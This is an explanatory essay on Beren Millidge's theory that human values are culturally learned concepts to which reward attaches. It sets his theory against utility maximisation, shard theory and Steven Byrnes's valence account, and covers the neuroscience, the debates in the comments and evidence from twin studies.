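# Beren Millidge's "Computational Anatomy of Human Values" and What It Implies for AI Alignment

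## What question does the essay ask, and what view of human values does it reject?

*The Computational Anatomy of Human Values* is an essay by Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, about what human values are in computational terms and how brains acquire them. Millidge published it on his blog on 3 April 2023 and posted it three days later to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The essay is part of the literature on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue.

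Beren Millidge studied psychology, philosophy and linguistics at Oxford, then took a master's degree in artificial intelligence and a doctorate in machine learning and computational neuroscience at Edinburgh. He returned to Oxford for postdoctoral work. In *A warm welcome to Beren*, the university's Brain Network Dynamics Unit described his aim as merging machine learning with neuroscience. He later led research at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and now leads the technical teams at Zyphra, an AI company he cofounded in 2023.

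Millidge argues that most of what people call their values consists of concepts, such as justice or honesty, that they learned from their culture, mainly through language. These concepts are only loosely tied to innate drives such as hunger, and can steer behaviour independently of those drives. If he is right, an AI that learns from human writing should form similar concepts, and the harder task is to make it act on them reliably.

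Millidge warns at the start that the essay goes far beyond established science and is "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects", though he believes its core point. He asks what kind of thing a value is, how it forms and how it comes to guide action, but takes no position on which values are the true ones. He credits the influence of Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's innate drives with AI safety in mind, and of shard theory, the work of Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. According to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), shard theory treats values as influences on decisions, built by past rewards and activated by particular contexts.

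### The basic ideas

Suppose a woman named Ruth grows up eating meat, reads a book about farming at thirty and becomes a vegetarian. As a child, she listens to people talk. Her brain predicts what will come next and adjusts when the prediction is wrong, without anyone having to supply labels or rewards. This is self-supervised learning, which Millidge usually calls "unsupervised": learning by predicting some parts of the data from other parts. Language models learn from text in much the same way.

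Through years of prediction, Ruth has built a world model, which she uses to anticipate what she will observe. Each concept in it has a position in a latent space, the space of the model's internal representations, where related concepts lie close together. "Cruelty" is near "suffering" and far from "Tuesday". Cruelty is also a value concept, which means only that Ruth has learned to represent it. At twenty she ate meat, even though she could explain perfectly well what cruelty to animals was.

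Reinforcement learning uses a different signal, reward. An action that brings reward becomes more likely in similar circumstances. Evolution fixed some rewards, called primary rewards, such as the taste of fat and salt. Ruth learns to expect others. The smell of frying bacon pleases her before she has eaten anything because she has learned a reward model, a function that predicts how rewarding a state or concept is. A concept's valence is the good or bad rating it receives, and "abattoir" has a bad valence for Ruth after the book.

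Ruth can then choose her lunch in two ways. In her usual café she orders what she always orders, because it was good before. This is model-free control, which repeats actions that were rewarded in the past without predicting their results. In a foreign city, with an unfamiliar menu, she imagines each dish, works out what is probably in it and picks the best. This is model-based control. Researchers define "model-based" differently. Byrnes calls the whole brain a model-based system because the cortex supplies a model. Millidge, writing as beren in *All of beren's Comments + Replies*, uses the term only for systems that choose by explicitly running the model forward, which is the sense his argument requires. Byrnes replied that the difference was one of terminology.

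### Why study the target at all

Many people who work on alignment put off studying human values because they think researchers should first learn how to align an AI to an arbitrary goal. Millidge traces this attitude partly to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, although the thesis does not imply that values can wait. He also suspects snobbery, because the study of values sounds like woolly philosophy while alignment sounds like respectable computer science.

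Millidge replies that the goal and the method are not always separate, so facts about the goal can make the method easier. He concedes in a footnote that a sufficiently powerful alignment technology should work for any set of values. But that is the hardest version of the problem, and computer scientists often avoid a hard general problem by using what they know about the particular case. For example, a program that can sort *n* items only by comparing them two at a time needs on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons. If the programmer knows that the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, the program can count how often each mark occurs and needs no comparisons.

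People write about values constantly, which would help language models learn them. In a later comment under the username beren, Millidge argued that language models already represent human values well, so training only has to give those concepts priority. He added that this would be different for an arbitrary alien morality that human text does not contain.

This is a good argument, but knowing the target saves work only if the knowledge is correct. It saves the most work if values are learned and largely verbal, as Millidge believes. If the values worth copying depend on innate mechanisms that text does not convey, the same advice to study the target would require researchers to study the brainstem.

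Millidge also cites people as an existence proof. They are general intelligences, and many of them follow some moral code, so it must be possible to build an agent that does. This is hard to dispute, but it does not show that the process that works on people would work on a machine. "Some level of alignment", his phrase for what humans achieve, is also a modest standard for a system much more powerful than a person.

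### Six observations against the utility maximiser

The picture that Millidge wants to clear away comes from economics and decision theory. A utility function *U* assigns a number to every outcome. A utility maximiser considers each available action *a*, works out the expected utility

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *U*(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and takes the action with the highest total. Alignment researchers have often imagined advanced AI in this form. Millidge thinks it describes people badly, for six reasons.

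1. People do not seem to optimise very strongly for anything, except perhaps the satisfaction of basic drives. A starving Ruth would cross the city for food. She does not arrange her life so as to minimise the suffering of animals.

2. People often do not know what they want out of life. Millidge holds that a utility maximiser never faces this kind of doubt, which is too strong, because an agent can maximise expected utility while unsure which of several utility functions is the right one. Beren himself later praised work on AI agents that represent their uncertainty about human values.

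3. Values are often contradictory and depend on the situation. Ruth refuses veal, wears leather shoes and eats her grandmother's chicken soup.

4. People often act against the values they profess. Some of this is lying for advantage, which a utility maximiser would do too, as Millidge allows. The bacon that Ruth eats after a bad night, and regrets, is better evidence.

5. People change their values, sometimes dramatically, after a conversation, under social pressure, on joining a new culture or simply from reading. A maximiser also changes its plans when it learns new facts. Ruth's conversion therefore counts against the model only if the book altered what she cares about, and did more than correct her beliefs about farms.

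6. Most widely held ethical systems do not reduce to consequences. Millidge calls consequentialism and utilitarianism highly artificial doctrines, which took thousands of years to invent and which almost everyone finds hard to feel viscerally. In the later comments beren put this a little differently: some people today do feel utilitarian concern viscerally, because long exposure has carried it from their world models into the way they evaluate things.

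Millidge treats all this as obvious from everyday life and cites no experiments. Most readers will recognise the behaviour, but how much it proves depends on what "utility maximiser" means. On the loosest definition, any behaviour fits the model. A function that assigns 1 to the exact life Ruth leads, leather shoes included, and 0 to every other possible life makes her a perfect utility maximiser, but it predicts nothing. The observations are evidence against the version that people find useful, in which the function is fairly simple, stays fixed and explains many choices at once.

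The observations are less useful for choosing a replacement. Someone with a dozen conflicting innate drives, such as those for comfort, status, food and company, would also contradict herself and break her resolutions, even if culture had contributed little. Observation 5 fits Millidge's theory best, because a book has no obvious way to change an innate drive. But a critic could still say that the book appealed to compassion Ruth was born with.

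Millidge himself concludes that people "do not have the wiring to be true utility maximizers" and that calling them irrational misses the point. This is a claim about the mechanism that produces behaviour, not just about behaviour, and it rests on a distinction he had drawn before.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

The earlier post is Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Direct optimisation means searching, at the moment of decision, for the action that scores best on an explicit objective. A chess program does this when it searches a tree of possible moves and replies and picks the most promising branch. In amortised optimisation, the system learns beforehand from many problems and their solutions, then uses what it learned to answer new problems without a fresh search. The name comes from spreading a cost over time, because learning takes a lot of computation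 but supports many later uses that each take little.

A reader who found the post's equations confusing proposed a simpler pair. For a direct optimiser facing situation *x*,

*g*(*x*) = the *y* in *A* that minimises *L*(*y*),

where *A* is the set of actions it can explore and *L* measures how bad each one is. For an amortised optimiser,

*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*; φ̂),

where *f* is a learned function, such as a neural network, and φ̂ is the setting of its parameters that gave the smallest average error on a dataset of situations paired with good answers. In the first formula the minimising happens every time the system acts. In the second it happened during training, and acting just means evaluating *f*.

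With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best solution, while an amortised one would reach only the best guess its data support. In chess, a search program needs only the rules and a great deal of computation, but a purely amortised player would have to see millions of games. Amortised methods gain the advantage in large and uncertain environments, where the possibilities multiply too fast to search. Successful systems usually combine the two methods. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, used learned judgements to decide which moves to search.

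The distinction roughly matches that between model-based and model-free control, and cognitive scientists have long studied which of these people use. According to the Conjecture post, they use both. On familiar tasks, or when distracted or multitasking, people respond in an almost entirely amortised way, as Ruth does in her usual café. When a task is new and difficult and they have energy to spare, they can plan. "Humans are not utility maximisers" is therefore a claim about how much of human behaviour is amortised and how much is planned. Turner suggested one way to measure this in an exchange collected on beren's comment page. He remarked that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, still played extremely well with its search removed, which means that most of its strength lay in what it had learned. Giving people extra tasks is a crude version of the same test, because it leaves them less capacity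 to plan.

Millidge cares about the proportions because they change what a designer can control. An unlimited direct optimiser's behaviour depends entirely on its objective, and a small mistake in that objective can lead to behaviour unlike anything seen before. An amortised system tends to stay near its training data, so designers can also influence it through their choice of data, and might be able to imprint on it a "general fuzzy notion" of human values. Readers of the post objected that this makes amortised systems sound too benign. Training may produce a network that does its own search, as Millidge acknowledges in a postscript, and people can build a planner on top of a network that doesn't.

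### Do people optimise strongly after all?

A commenter on LessWrong accepted most of the six observations for average people today but rejected them for more intelligent and reflective people. The commenter argued that startup founders, professional athletes and people looking for a partner all optimise hard, but their aims just look normal, and that eating and sleeping are constraints they satisfy along the way. The commenter named the aim itself as coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and said it did not feel dependent on the situation.

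Millidge replied that he had never denied that people optimise for outcomes, which he called a crucial part of human intelligence. He argues that people are mainly amortised optimisers who have learned to approximate direct optimisation, because direct optimisation itself takes too much computation in a complicated world. He thinks even the most driven founder is probably closer to the average person than to a true utility maximiser. He also used the commenter's own example, coherent extrapolated volition, to support his view. No sensor in the brain detects it, and evolution attached no reward to it. The commenter was devoted to it even though it exists only as an abstract, verbal idea. In the essay, Millidge tries to explain how a brain comes to care about something so remote from primary reward.

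The commenter was not persuaded, and argued that it doesn't matter whether a trader beats the market or a grandmaster wins a game by search or by learned approximation, since either method would be deadly in an AI with the wrong aims. This seems right about the danger, and it weakens the Conjecture post's suggestion that amortised agents are likely to be much safer. It is a weaker objection to the essay, which asks how a mind comes to have the aims it has. The mechanism matters a good deal to that question, because a goal somebody wrote down and a concept absorbed from a culture go wrong in different ways and need different fixes.

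The commenter's remark about reflective people raises a harder problem, because the six observations describe people as they are and don't cover where reflection leads. Richard Ngo, who posts as ricraz, made a similar complaint about shard theory in *ricraz's shortform*. He wrote that its advocates are so intent on rebutting the idea of a rational maximiser that they neglect how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Ngo's essay *Value systematization* describes one way this can happen, in which a person replaces a messy set of values with simpler ones that cover more cases. For example, ordinary concern for other people's welfare can develop into thorough utilitarianism.

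Millidge partly agrees. He observes that more intelligent people seem to rely more on explicit reasoning, and that many people say they would like their habits and instincts to influence them less. He takes this as circumstantial evidence that people might not keep their current mix of reasoning, habit and instinct if they reflected on it. Another commenter doubts this and guesses that many people, including some of the cleverest, would enjoy being more spontaneous and instinctive. Nobody in the discussion had data. Ruth might notice her leather shoes and give them up to be consistent, or she might decide that consistency matters less to her than her grandmother's soup.

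## How does a brain come to have values, on Millidge's account?

Ruth began to care about factory farming at thirty, though evolution could not have given her an instinct about it. Millidge explains this by dividing the brain into parts that learn to predict, parts that learn from reward, and a part that learns to steer the predictions. He thinks machine learning and neuroscience have "just about converged" on this picture at a high level, though he calls the neurophysiology highly contentious.

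### The parts and what they do

The sensory cortices take up most of the brain's volume and build the world model by prediction, turning raw sights and sounds into compact representations. The language areas do the same with speech and writing. The hippocampus adds personal memories, which help Ruth remain recognisably the same person from year to year.

A brain with only these parts could predict but would have no reason to act. Millidge locates the basic machinery of action in the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, which he treats as a model-free learner with two components. A critic estimates how good the current situation is, and an actor proposes what to do. Both learn from dopamine, which cells in two small midbrain regions release. In the textbook version, the dopamine signal is a reward prediction error,

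δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where *r* is the reward just received, *V*(*s*) is the critic's estimate for the previous situation, *V*(*s*′) is its estimate for the new one, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If Ruth tries an unfamiliar bakery and the cake is better than she expected, δ is positive and she becomes more likely to go there again.

Two connections in this system matter most to Millidge. The first carries the world model's representations to the basal ganglia, so reward can attach to an abstract concept as well as to a smell. He calls this the key point of the essay because it lets people desire justice as well as food. The second carries signals from the cortex to the dopamine regions, which also receive signals from the brainstem's detectors of food and pain. He says these regions function, in computational terms, as reward models.

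The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, lets people override habits. In the Stroop task, for example, people might see the word "red" printed in blue ink and have to say "blue" instead of reading the word. Millidge compares this region to a controller attached to a language model. The controller learns through reward which prompts to give the model. For a long addition, it might have the model add one column, note the carry and go on to the next. On this view, planning is also a learned skill. It is slow because the brain does a great deal in parallel but little in sequence, so a few planned steps take many rounds of thought.

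The idea of a learned controller comes from work on meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, in which one learning process produces another. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that dopamine slowly adjusts the connections in the prefrontal network until the network's activity can itself carry out reinforcement learning. For example, someone who has played hundreds of slot machines learns to work out quickly which of two new ones pays better. The connections need not change while she does this, because her brain's ongoing activity tracks recent wins and losses. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-learned models of cognition*, extended this approach to models of the mind more generally. Wang co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent support.

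### From talk to caring

Millidge describes five steps by which people acquire values. With Ruth as the example, they go like this:

1. Reward trains particular habits, or shards. Ruth learns as a toddler that sharing a toy gets a smile and that hitting gets her into trouble. These habits need not be consistent with each other.
2. People talk and reflect, and over generations their culture develops general concepts such as kindness and cruelty. Ruth learns these by prediction, as she learns the rest of her language.
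3. The concepts become prominent in her world model. They help to explain what people do, people discuss them constantly, and her parents teach them deliberately.
4. Reward attaches to the concepts. Ruth can already predict which acts people will call cruel, and they praise or blame her accordingly. Her culture also keeps "kind" close to "good", a word she already rates highly. Her reward model learns to give a high score to whatever counts as kind.
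5. Reward then builds habits of thought and action around the concepts. Ruth begins to notice who has been left out of a game, and to do something about it.

Understanding comes before caring in this sequence. This fits Ruth at twenty, when she could explain cruelty to animals but still ate ham. The book she read at thirty moved "bacon" closer to "cruelty", which she already rated badly, so it did not need to create a new value.

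The fourth step is the least convincing. Millidge says that reward can attach to value concepts "relatively easily" because they are prominent, but prominence does not determine whether a concept is rated good or bad. Praise and blame have to determine that, at least at first, and they work only if Ruth already cares about approval. In a comment on shard theory, Millidge said the key difficulty is understanding how basic rewards make people truly want particular outcomes, rather than the reward or approval that comes with them.

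### Two routes from a concept to an action

When Ruth is hungry, primary reward does plenty to guide her behavior. Millidge thinks it guides her much less once she is fed and warm, a premise his critics dispute. She still has to choose what to do with her afternoon, and he describes two ways a value concept can influence what she does.

One is to plan by conditioning the world model, which means fixing part of a description and letting the model fill in the rest. Ruth sees someone bullying a colleague in a meeting and wonders what she should do. In the notation of probability, her brain produces plans in proportion to

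P(plan | situation, "I should do this") ∝ P("I should do this" | plan, situation) × P(plan | situation).

The last factor favours plans that people commonly follow in such situations, and the one before it favours plans that people would call right. Ruth will probably speak up, or have a quiet word with the colleague afterwards. She does not have to simulate the consequences of every option. Some AI systems, such as decision transformers, work in a similar way. A decision transformer is a network trained on records of actions and the rewards that followed. When a user specifies a high reward, it generates actions of the kind that usually led to one.

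The plans depend on what Ruth's culture has associated with "should". In a society that expected people to answer insults with a duel, the same procedure would produce a plan to duel.

Steven Byrnes objects to the general idea that prediction can select actions. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), he points out that his world model can represent a future in which he gets out of bed just as well as one in which he stays there, so something else has to choose between them. He says this is valence. If the thought of getting up has positive valence, it persists and he probably gets up. If not, another thought replaces it. Millidge has a partial answer, because on his account reward has already trained the prefrontal controller to query what it should do and act on the result. But then conditioning still depends on past rewards, so it does not bypass the reward system entirely, although Millidge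 says it can.

The other route is a loop through the dopamine regions. Millidge suggests that evolution let the cortex influence reward so that it could correct crude signals from older parts of the brain. A snake in a photograph, for instance, should not cause the same fear as a snake on the path. But the same connections would also let the cortex generate its own rewards. When Ruth refuses a sausage at a barbecue and recognises this as kind, that recognition produces a small reward, which trains the basal ganglia and the prefrontal cortex and makes refusing slightly easier the next time. The loop changes her over months, more slowly than conditioning, which can change what she does that same afternoon.

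Millidge does not say what limits the loop, but something must, since people cannot make a dull job delightful just by deciding that it is. Byrnes describes a similar mechanism with a limit. In his account, the brain learns to guess a thought's valence from its past valences, and the guess takes effect as a "self-fulfilling prophecy" unless an innate drive overrides it. Boredom or pain can therefore correct a valence that has become too positive.

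### Where values are stored, and why people break their resolutions

On Millidge's account, Ruth's vegetarianism exists in three places. Her world model contains the concepts, with "bacon" now near "cruelty". Her reward model contains ratings of those concepts, and her prefrontal cortex contains habits of thought, such as looking for the vegetarian dishes first. Reading can change the concepts in an evening, but the ratings depend on reward and the habits on repetition, so the three can easily conflict.

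Suppose that Ruth reads about mussels, decides that they cannot suffer, and no longer minds the idea of eating them. She may still skip them on every menu for years, out of habit. Her ratings can also conflict. She disapproves of both eating meat and wasting food, so she is torn when a friend offers her leftover meat lasagne. Finally, she may eat the bacon after a bad night. Thirty years of eating fat and salt trained her basal ganglia directly, without concepts like cruelty, and this training can override her disapproval when she is tired. Millidge identifies this last case with ordinary temptation.

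In another comment, Millidge describes the conflict as one between two value functions, one in the cortex that draws on everything a person has read and heard, and one in the basal ganglia that draws on rewards the person has experienced. Ruth has read a lot about heroin but never tried it, so her two value functions would probably disagree at times. Byrnes replied that he would call only the basal ganglia's version the actual value function, and the cortical one the person's learned concept of a value function. He saw no other disagreement, but on his usage, Ruth's opinion of heroin is closer to a belief about what is good for her than to a desire.

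Byrnes also has a simpler explanation of why people fall short of the values they profess, and it does not need separate stores. When a smoker announces that he is going to quit, only the thought of saying so has to feel good. Speaking makes him think about how he will appear to his listener, while the cigarettes he will miss are vague and in the future. When he lights a cigarette, the taste and smell are immediate. The same valence system evaluates the two thoughts differently, even if he was sincere. This explains better than Millidge's account why professed values are usually more flattering than behaviour, though Millidge's better explains why Ruth goes on avoiding mussels when nobody is listening and she no longer has a reason. The two explanations are compatible, and both are probably needed.

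### How a good name spreads

A reward model cannot learn about every concept separately, so it has to generalise from concepts it has already rated to others nearby. This has a side effect, which a small calculation can illustrate. Let each concept be a point with two coordinates, and let the reward model be

*r*(*x*) = *w* · *x*, with *w* = (1, 0),

so that only the first coordinate affects the score. Concept A, say "freedom", is at (1, 0) and scores 1. Concept B, say "lower tariffs", is at (0, 1) and scores 0. A politician then mentions the two together in every speech. Listeners learn to expect one with the other, and B moves 30% of the way towards A:

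B′ = (0, 1) + 0.3 × [(1, 0) − (0, 1)] = (0.3, 0.7).

B now scores 0.3, although nobody has rewarded the listeners for anything to do with tariffs and the reward model has not changed. A second move of 30% would raise the score to 0.51, and a third to about 0.66. The pairing may also move A, so a campaign can lower the scores of the good words it uses. If "freedom" shifts 10% of the way towards the original B, it moves to (0.9, 0.1) and its score falls to 0.9.

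Experience could correct the mistake. If lower tariffs close a listener's factory, the listener's reward model can learn a weight of about −0.43 on the second coordinate, which returns B′ to zero and leaves the original A at 1. But most listeners have little direct experience of tariffs, so their reward models may never learn this weight.

Millidge believes that almost all propaganda works like this, as does a worrying share of ordinary argument. The same mechanism, he says, explains why people who share one political opinion often share several logically unrelated ones. If Ruth's friends care about animals and also oppose nuclear power, she will hear about the two together, and her approval of one will spread to the other. He took the example from Scott Alexander's *Ethnic Tension And Meaningless Arguments* (2014), which describes a game where one player tries to attach as much "good karma"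 as possible to a vague concept, such as a country, while the other attaches bad karma. Millidge adds a reason why the game works, and argues that any mind will be vulnerable to it if that mind keeps learning by prediction, receives few rewards and corrects its ratings slowly. He doubts that forming opinions this way is even a mistake, since nobody can work out every question from first principles.

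Byrnes proposes a different mechanism for much of the same behaviour. In his account, if one thought often leads to another, the first gradually takes on some of the second's valence. Someone who keeps thinking of a New Year's resolution and then of a cold, noisy gym will find the resolution less appealing and the gym a little more bearable. In the toy example, B would stay at (0, 1) and *w* would change to (1, 0.3). B again scores 0.3, so measuring only how much listeners like B could not distinguish the two mechanisms, but measuring how similar they find A and B might. Millidge's mechanism shrinks the distance between A and B from 1.41 to 0.99, so listeners should come to see freedom and tariffs as more alike, while Byrnes's leaves the distance unchanged.

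In laboratory experiments on evaluative conditioning, people come to like a neutral picture more after seeing it beside pleasant ones. This supports the general idea, but the effect tends to be stronger in people who noticed the pairing, which counts somewhat against Millidge's remark that completely mindless repetition often works.

The calculation also assumes that valence adds linearly. Byrnes accepts this as an approximation, but it has obvious difficulties. For example, Ruth dislikes abattoirs and would be delighted to hear that one had closed, even though the thought of its closing includes the thought of an abattoir. Byrnes answers that the disliked thing, as the target of someone's opposition, is a separate concept with its own valence. That may be true, but if every exception can become a new concept, the linear model rules out very little. He says he does not know the details, and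 would not publish them if he did, because they would help people build artificial general intelligence.

### Does reward also shape the concepts?

Kaj Sotala connected values, concepts and reward seven years before Millidge. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function through the good or bad feelings attached to them. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates future reward, so a state can have high value without being rewarding itself if it reliably leads to reward. Sotala also described feelings spreading between related concepts. For example, someone who was assaulted on a particular street may later be afraid just thinking about that street.

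The two accounts differ on where the concepts come from. Sotala thinks they group together situations that are similar in reward. Millidge thinks that prediction forms the concepts and that reward attaches to them later. Sotala's evidence includes an AI system that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. In Space Invaders, it represented positions of similar value close together, even when they looked different on the screen. But that system learned only from reward, so its concepts could hardly have been based on anything else. Brains also learn by prediction, so the result may not carry over to them.

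Byrnes takes a position between the two in *Valence & Beliefs* (2023). He argues that the brain treats valence as one more kind of sense data, which the world model learns to predict along with sights and sounds. Valence therefore helps determine which things the brain groups together. For example, someone who likes religion and dislikes Scientology will tend to say that Scientology is not really a religion. If Byrnes is right, ratings and concepts influence each other, and two people who read the same books can end up with different concepts for the same word. Millidge can accept this, because he says only that culture and personal history are the main influences, but it makes his three stores less separate than they look.

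Sotala admits that his framework does not fully explain inner conflict and suggests adding separate mental modules for short-term and long-term reward. Millidge's distinction between concepts, ratings and habits is a better attempt to explain such conflict. Neither account has yielded a prediction precise enough to test it.

### How much of the neuroscience holds up?

Byrnes liked the essay but questioned several of its terms. He did not see why Millidge called the dopamine regions reward models, when they might deliver the true reward. Millidge did not address this in his reply. Going by the formula for δ, both seem partly right, since *r* can come from innate detectors while *V* is learned. The source of *r* matters for the loop because if innate circuits fix it completely, the cortex can change what Ruth expects but cannot create a new reward.

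Byrnes's doubts about meta-RL are less serious for the theory, because Millidge's five steps would hold whether or not this kind of learning is described as meta-RL. Byrnes observed that a person can learn from experience both to use flashcards and to flatter vain and powerful people. Only the first looks like learning how to learn, but he suspected that the same part of the brain handles both. He would just say that people learn useful abstract habits. Millidge replied that he saw no great difference between the two descriptions, and that he was most uncertain about how this part of the prefrontal cortex works.

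Byrnes and Millidge disagreed more deeply about language. Byrnes saw no reason to give words a special role. He argued that people can value one meaning of an ambiguous word and not another, some struggle to put their values into words, and some have much less of an inner monologue than others. Millidge agreed about literal words, but said that by "linguistic" he meant abstract, high-level representations in the cortex, which language shapes and which mostly correspond to what people can say. This makes the theory more plausible, but it is a real concession. The essay's summary calls values "primarily linguistic concepts", which a reader would naturally take to mean something closer to words.

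Millidge also relies on studies that found similarities between language models and the brain. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best models then available could predict nearly all of the explainable variation in people's brain responses to sentences, and that models better at predicting the next word tended to fit the brain better. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that some of these tests are too easy. When researchers shuffled neighbouring data between the training and test sets, a crude measure of closeness in time did better than the language models. The similarity may well be real, but its size is uncertain, and it concerns how people process sentences rather than how they come to care about what the sentences describe.

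People who lose their language provide a more direct test. In 2016, Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley reviewed studies of people with global aphasia, who can barely speak or understand speech, usually because of a stroke. Some could still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what another person was thinking. This is strong evidence against the view that social reasoning is carried out in words, though working out what someone thinks is not the same as judging whether an act is wrong. The finding is compatible with Millidge's clarified view, because these patients had formed their concepts over decades of ordinary conversation. He should expect Ruth to keep refusing bacon if a stroke took away her language, even though she might never have started refusing it without the book.

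## How much of what people value depends on innate drives?

Praise could teach Ruth to be kind only because she already liked praise. Some of the rewards behind her learned values must therefore be innate, but people disagree about how much innate rewards still matter once she is an adult. Pope and Turner think simple innate rewards start the process, and a person's own experience then shapes most of what they value. Byrnes thinks evolved drives, including social ones, shape what people want for as long as they live. Millidge thinks these drives are mostly inactive when life is comfortable, and that culture then shapes what people want instead.

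### What Millidge takes from shard theory

Pope and Turner assume that evolution supplied some crude reward circuits and that most of the cortex learns its detailed connections from experience. Values then develop through credit assignment, in which the brain works out what to strengthen after a reward. In CHAI's example, someone sees a friend smile, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. With enough repetition, this produces a friendship shard, which influences the person's decisions mainly when friends are involved.

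Pope and Turner doubt that genes could specify such values directly. Byrnes, who makes a similar argument, points out that different people probably represent death with different neurons, and that a small child may not have the concept at all. Genes therefore cannot contain an instruction to connect those neurons to fear. They would have to produce a fear of death indirectly, perhaps by making pain unpleasant and leaving the child to learn what causes it.

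Millidge accepts much of shard theory, including the idea that reward leaves people with habits that can conflict. But he calls its emphasis on behaviour "highly misguided". He says the shards that matter govern patterns of thought about concepts. For Ruth, the important habit would be asking what an animal went through, which would lead her to order the lentils.

This criticism is partly unfair, because reward already strengthens thoughts in CHAI's summary. The larger difference is about where the content of values comes from. In a comment on shard theory, Millidge attributed human values to a long process of social construction, influenced by innate drives and by the rules that large groups need in order to stay together. Ruth got the idea of animal rights by reading about it, after other people had developed it over centuries, rather than through a series of rewarding encounters with cows.

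In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared shard theory with research on learning and identified a related gap. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but it does not address top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local. When Ruth became a vegetarian, she changed what she ordered in her café and what she ate at barbecues at the same time, whereas learning separately in each place would have taken much longer. The exception she makes for her grandmother's soup looks more like a shard because it is tied to one context.

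### Does reward go quiet once people are fed?

Millidge assumes that once people are fed and warm, primary reward becomes "extremely sparse and uncoordinated", which leaves culture to guide them. He thinks this also explains why comfortable people complain that life lacks meaning, since human minds evolved to pursue rewards under pressure. If he is right, cultural roles should lose their power when they threaten basic needs.

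An experiment from the 1940s gives this prediction mixed support. Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, put 36 conscientious objectors on roughly half their usual food for 24 weeks. They lost about a quarter of their weight and much of their interest in anything except food. Hunger affected their behavior much less than their thoughts. Some cheated, but most completed the experiment, which they had joined out of conviction.

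Byrnes disputes the premise. He says that a person who is neither hungry nor cold still wants social status, and that impressing one's friends is as much a primary reward as eating. He also uses status to explain why people wish they were more consistent. In his view, their ordinary desires come from hundreds of sources, such as hunger, sex and laziness, but their desires about what to desire come disproportionately from the drive for status, and so seem more consistent. He credits this idea to Robin Hanson, an economist who explains much of human behaviour as a pursuit of status.

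Millidge conceded that status brings primary rewards even to well-fed people. He did not accept that it directly explains almost everything they do, because they pursue it through more complex values. Byrnes agreed that the explanation is not direct and used himself as an example. Some social drive and his particular experiences led him to think it good to act with integrity. That value now motivates him a little even when he is certain that nobody would catch him acting without it.

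The two men end up fairly close, but Millidge has conceded more. If approval is a primary reward, then reward is not sparse for anyone in regular contact with other people. Ruth might receive approval a dozen times before lunch. His remaining claim, that culture determines which actions earn approval, seems right. Ruth gains her friends' respect by refusing ham, while a cousin in a farming village might gain respect by curing it.

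### Can drives shape the concepts themselves?

The commenter who guessed that many people would like to be more spontaneous also thought that Millidge had underestimated the drives. People had to reproduce as well as eat, so evolution probably gave them active drives for things like status, and older processes in the body still supply important rewards. The commenter had described this picture in an earlier post, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, in which the mind contains many subprograms. Each one tracks something like hunger or social standing, predicts a desirable level and prompts action when the actual level differs, so a good meal would satisfy one subprogram while the others kept running.

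Millidge agreed that status is directly rewarding and added that such drives influence which values spread through a culture. He repeated that the same drive can produce very different behaviour in different places.

The commenter also argued that reward steers what the world model learns. Millidge answered that the model learns mostly by prediction, so it is "somewhat orthogonal" to a person's goals, although goals affect what the person pays attention to. Another commenter thought this effect on attention was large, arguing that babies look at faces long before they have a practical use for them, and that adults may never consider an option that their world model represents badly. Millidge replied that inborn attention mainly speeds up learning, and that a purely predictive learner would discover faces anyway.

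Millidge is probably right about faces, which are hard to miss, but values are less clear-cut. If two sisters listen to the same family arguments, and one notices who is upset while the other notices who is winning, they will learn from different data and could reasonably come away with different ideas of fairness.

The commenter also worried that verbal values may be the ones that spread best. The part of the mind that talks also follows social rules and justifies behaviour to other people. An AI that learned from it might acquire the values expressed in successful slogans and miss much of what people care about. The commenter gave the example of a compassionate person who encounters an analytical framework and concludes that the best way to care is to recruit for a movement. Millidge accepted that this happens but doubted that it was necessarily bad, because any motivation towards an outside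 goal has to draw on a motive the person already has. Charities and cults both draw on existing motives, so his reply gives no way to tell a good use of compassion from a bad one.

### What twin studies can show

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, criticised shard theory in October 2022 as a relatively "blank slate" account of values. He cited evidence on heritability, the proportion of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Political values are about 40% heritable, he wrote, and researchers have also found genetic influences on religious belief, moral intuitions and vegetarianism. He thought this was hard to reconcile with the idea that values develop from a few crude rewards that everybody shares.

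Most of the evidence comes from twins. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* describes the usual method, which divides the variation in a trait into additive genetic influences (*A*), the environment that twins share (*C*) and everything else (*E*). Identical twins share essentially all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so their correlations should be

*r*(identical) = *A* + *C* and *r*(fraternal) = ½*A* + *C*.

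Subtracting one from the other gives

*A* = 2 × [*r*(identical) − *r*(fraternal)].

Suppose scores for concern about animals correlate at 0.45 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins. Then *A* is 0.40, *C* is 0.05 and *E* is the remaining 0.55. *E* includes measurement error as well as the friends, books and accidents that twins don't share.

*Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values, the abstract goals that guide people's choices. For most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, but leaving out the non-significant estimates tends to make the range look too high. The environment that twins shared generally had a weaker effect, while the environment they did not share contributed to every value.

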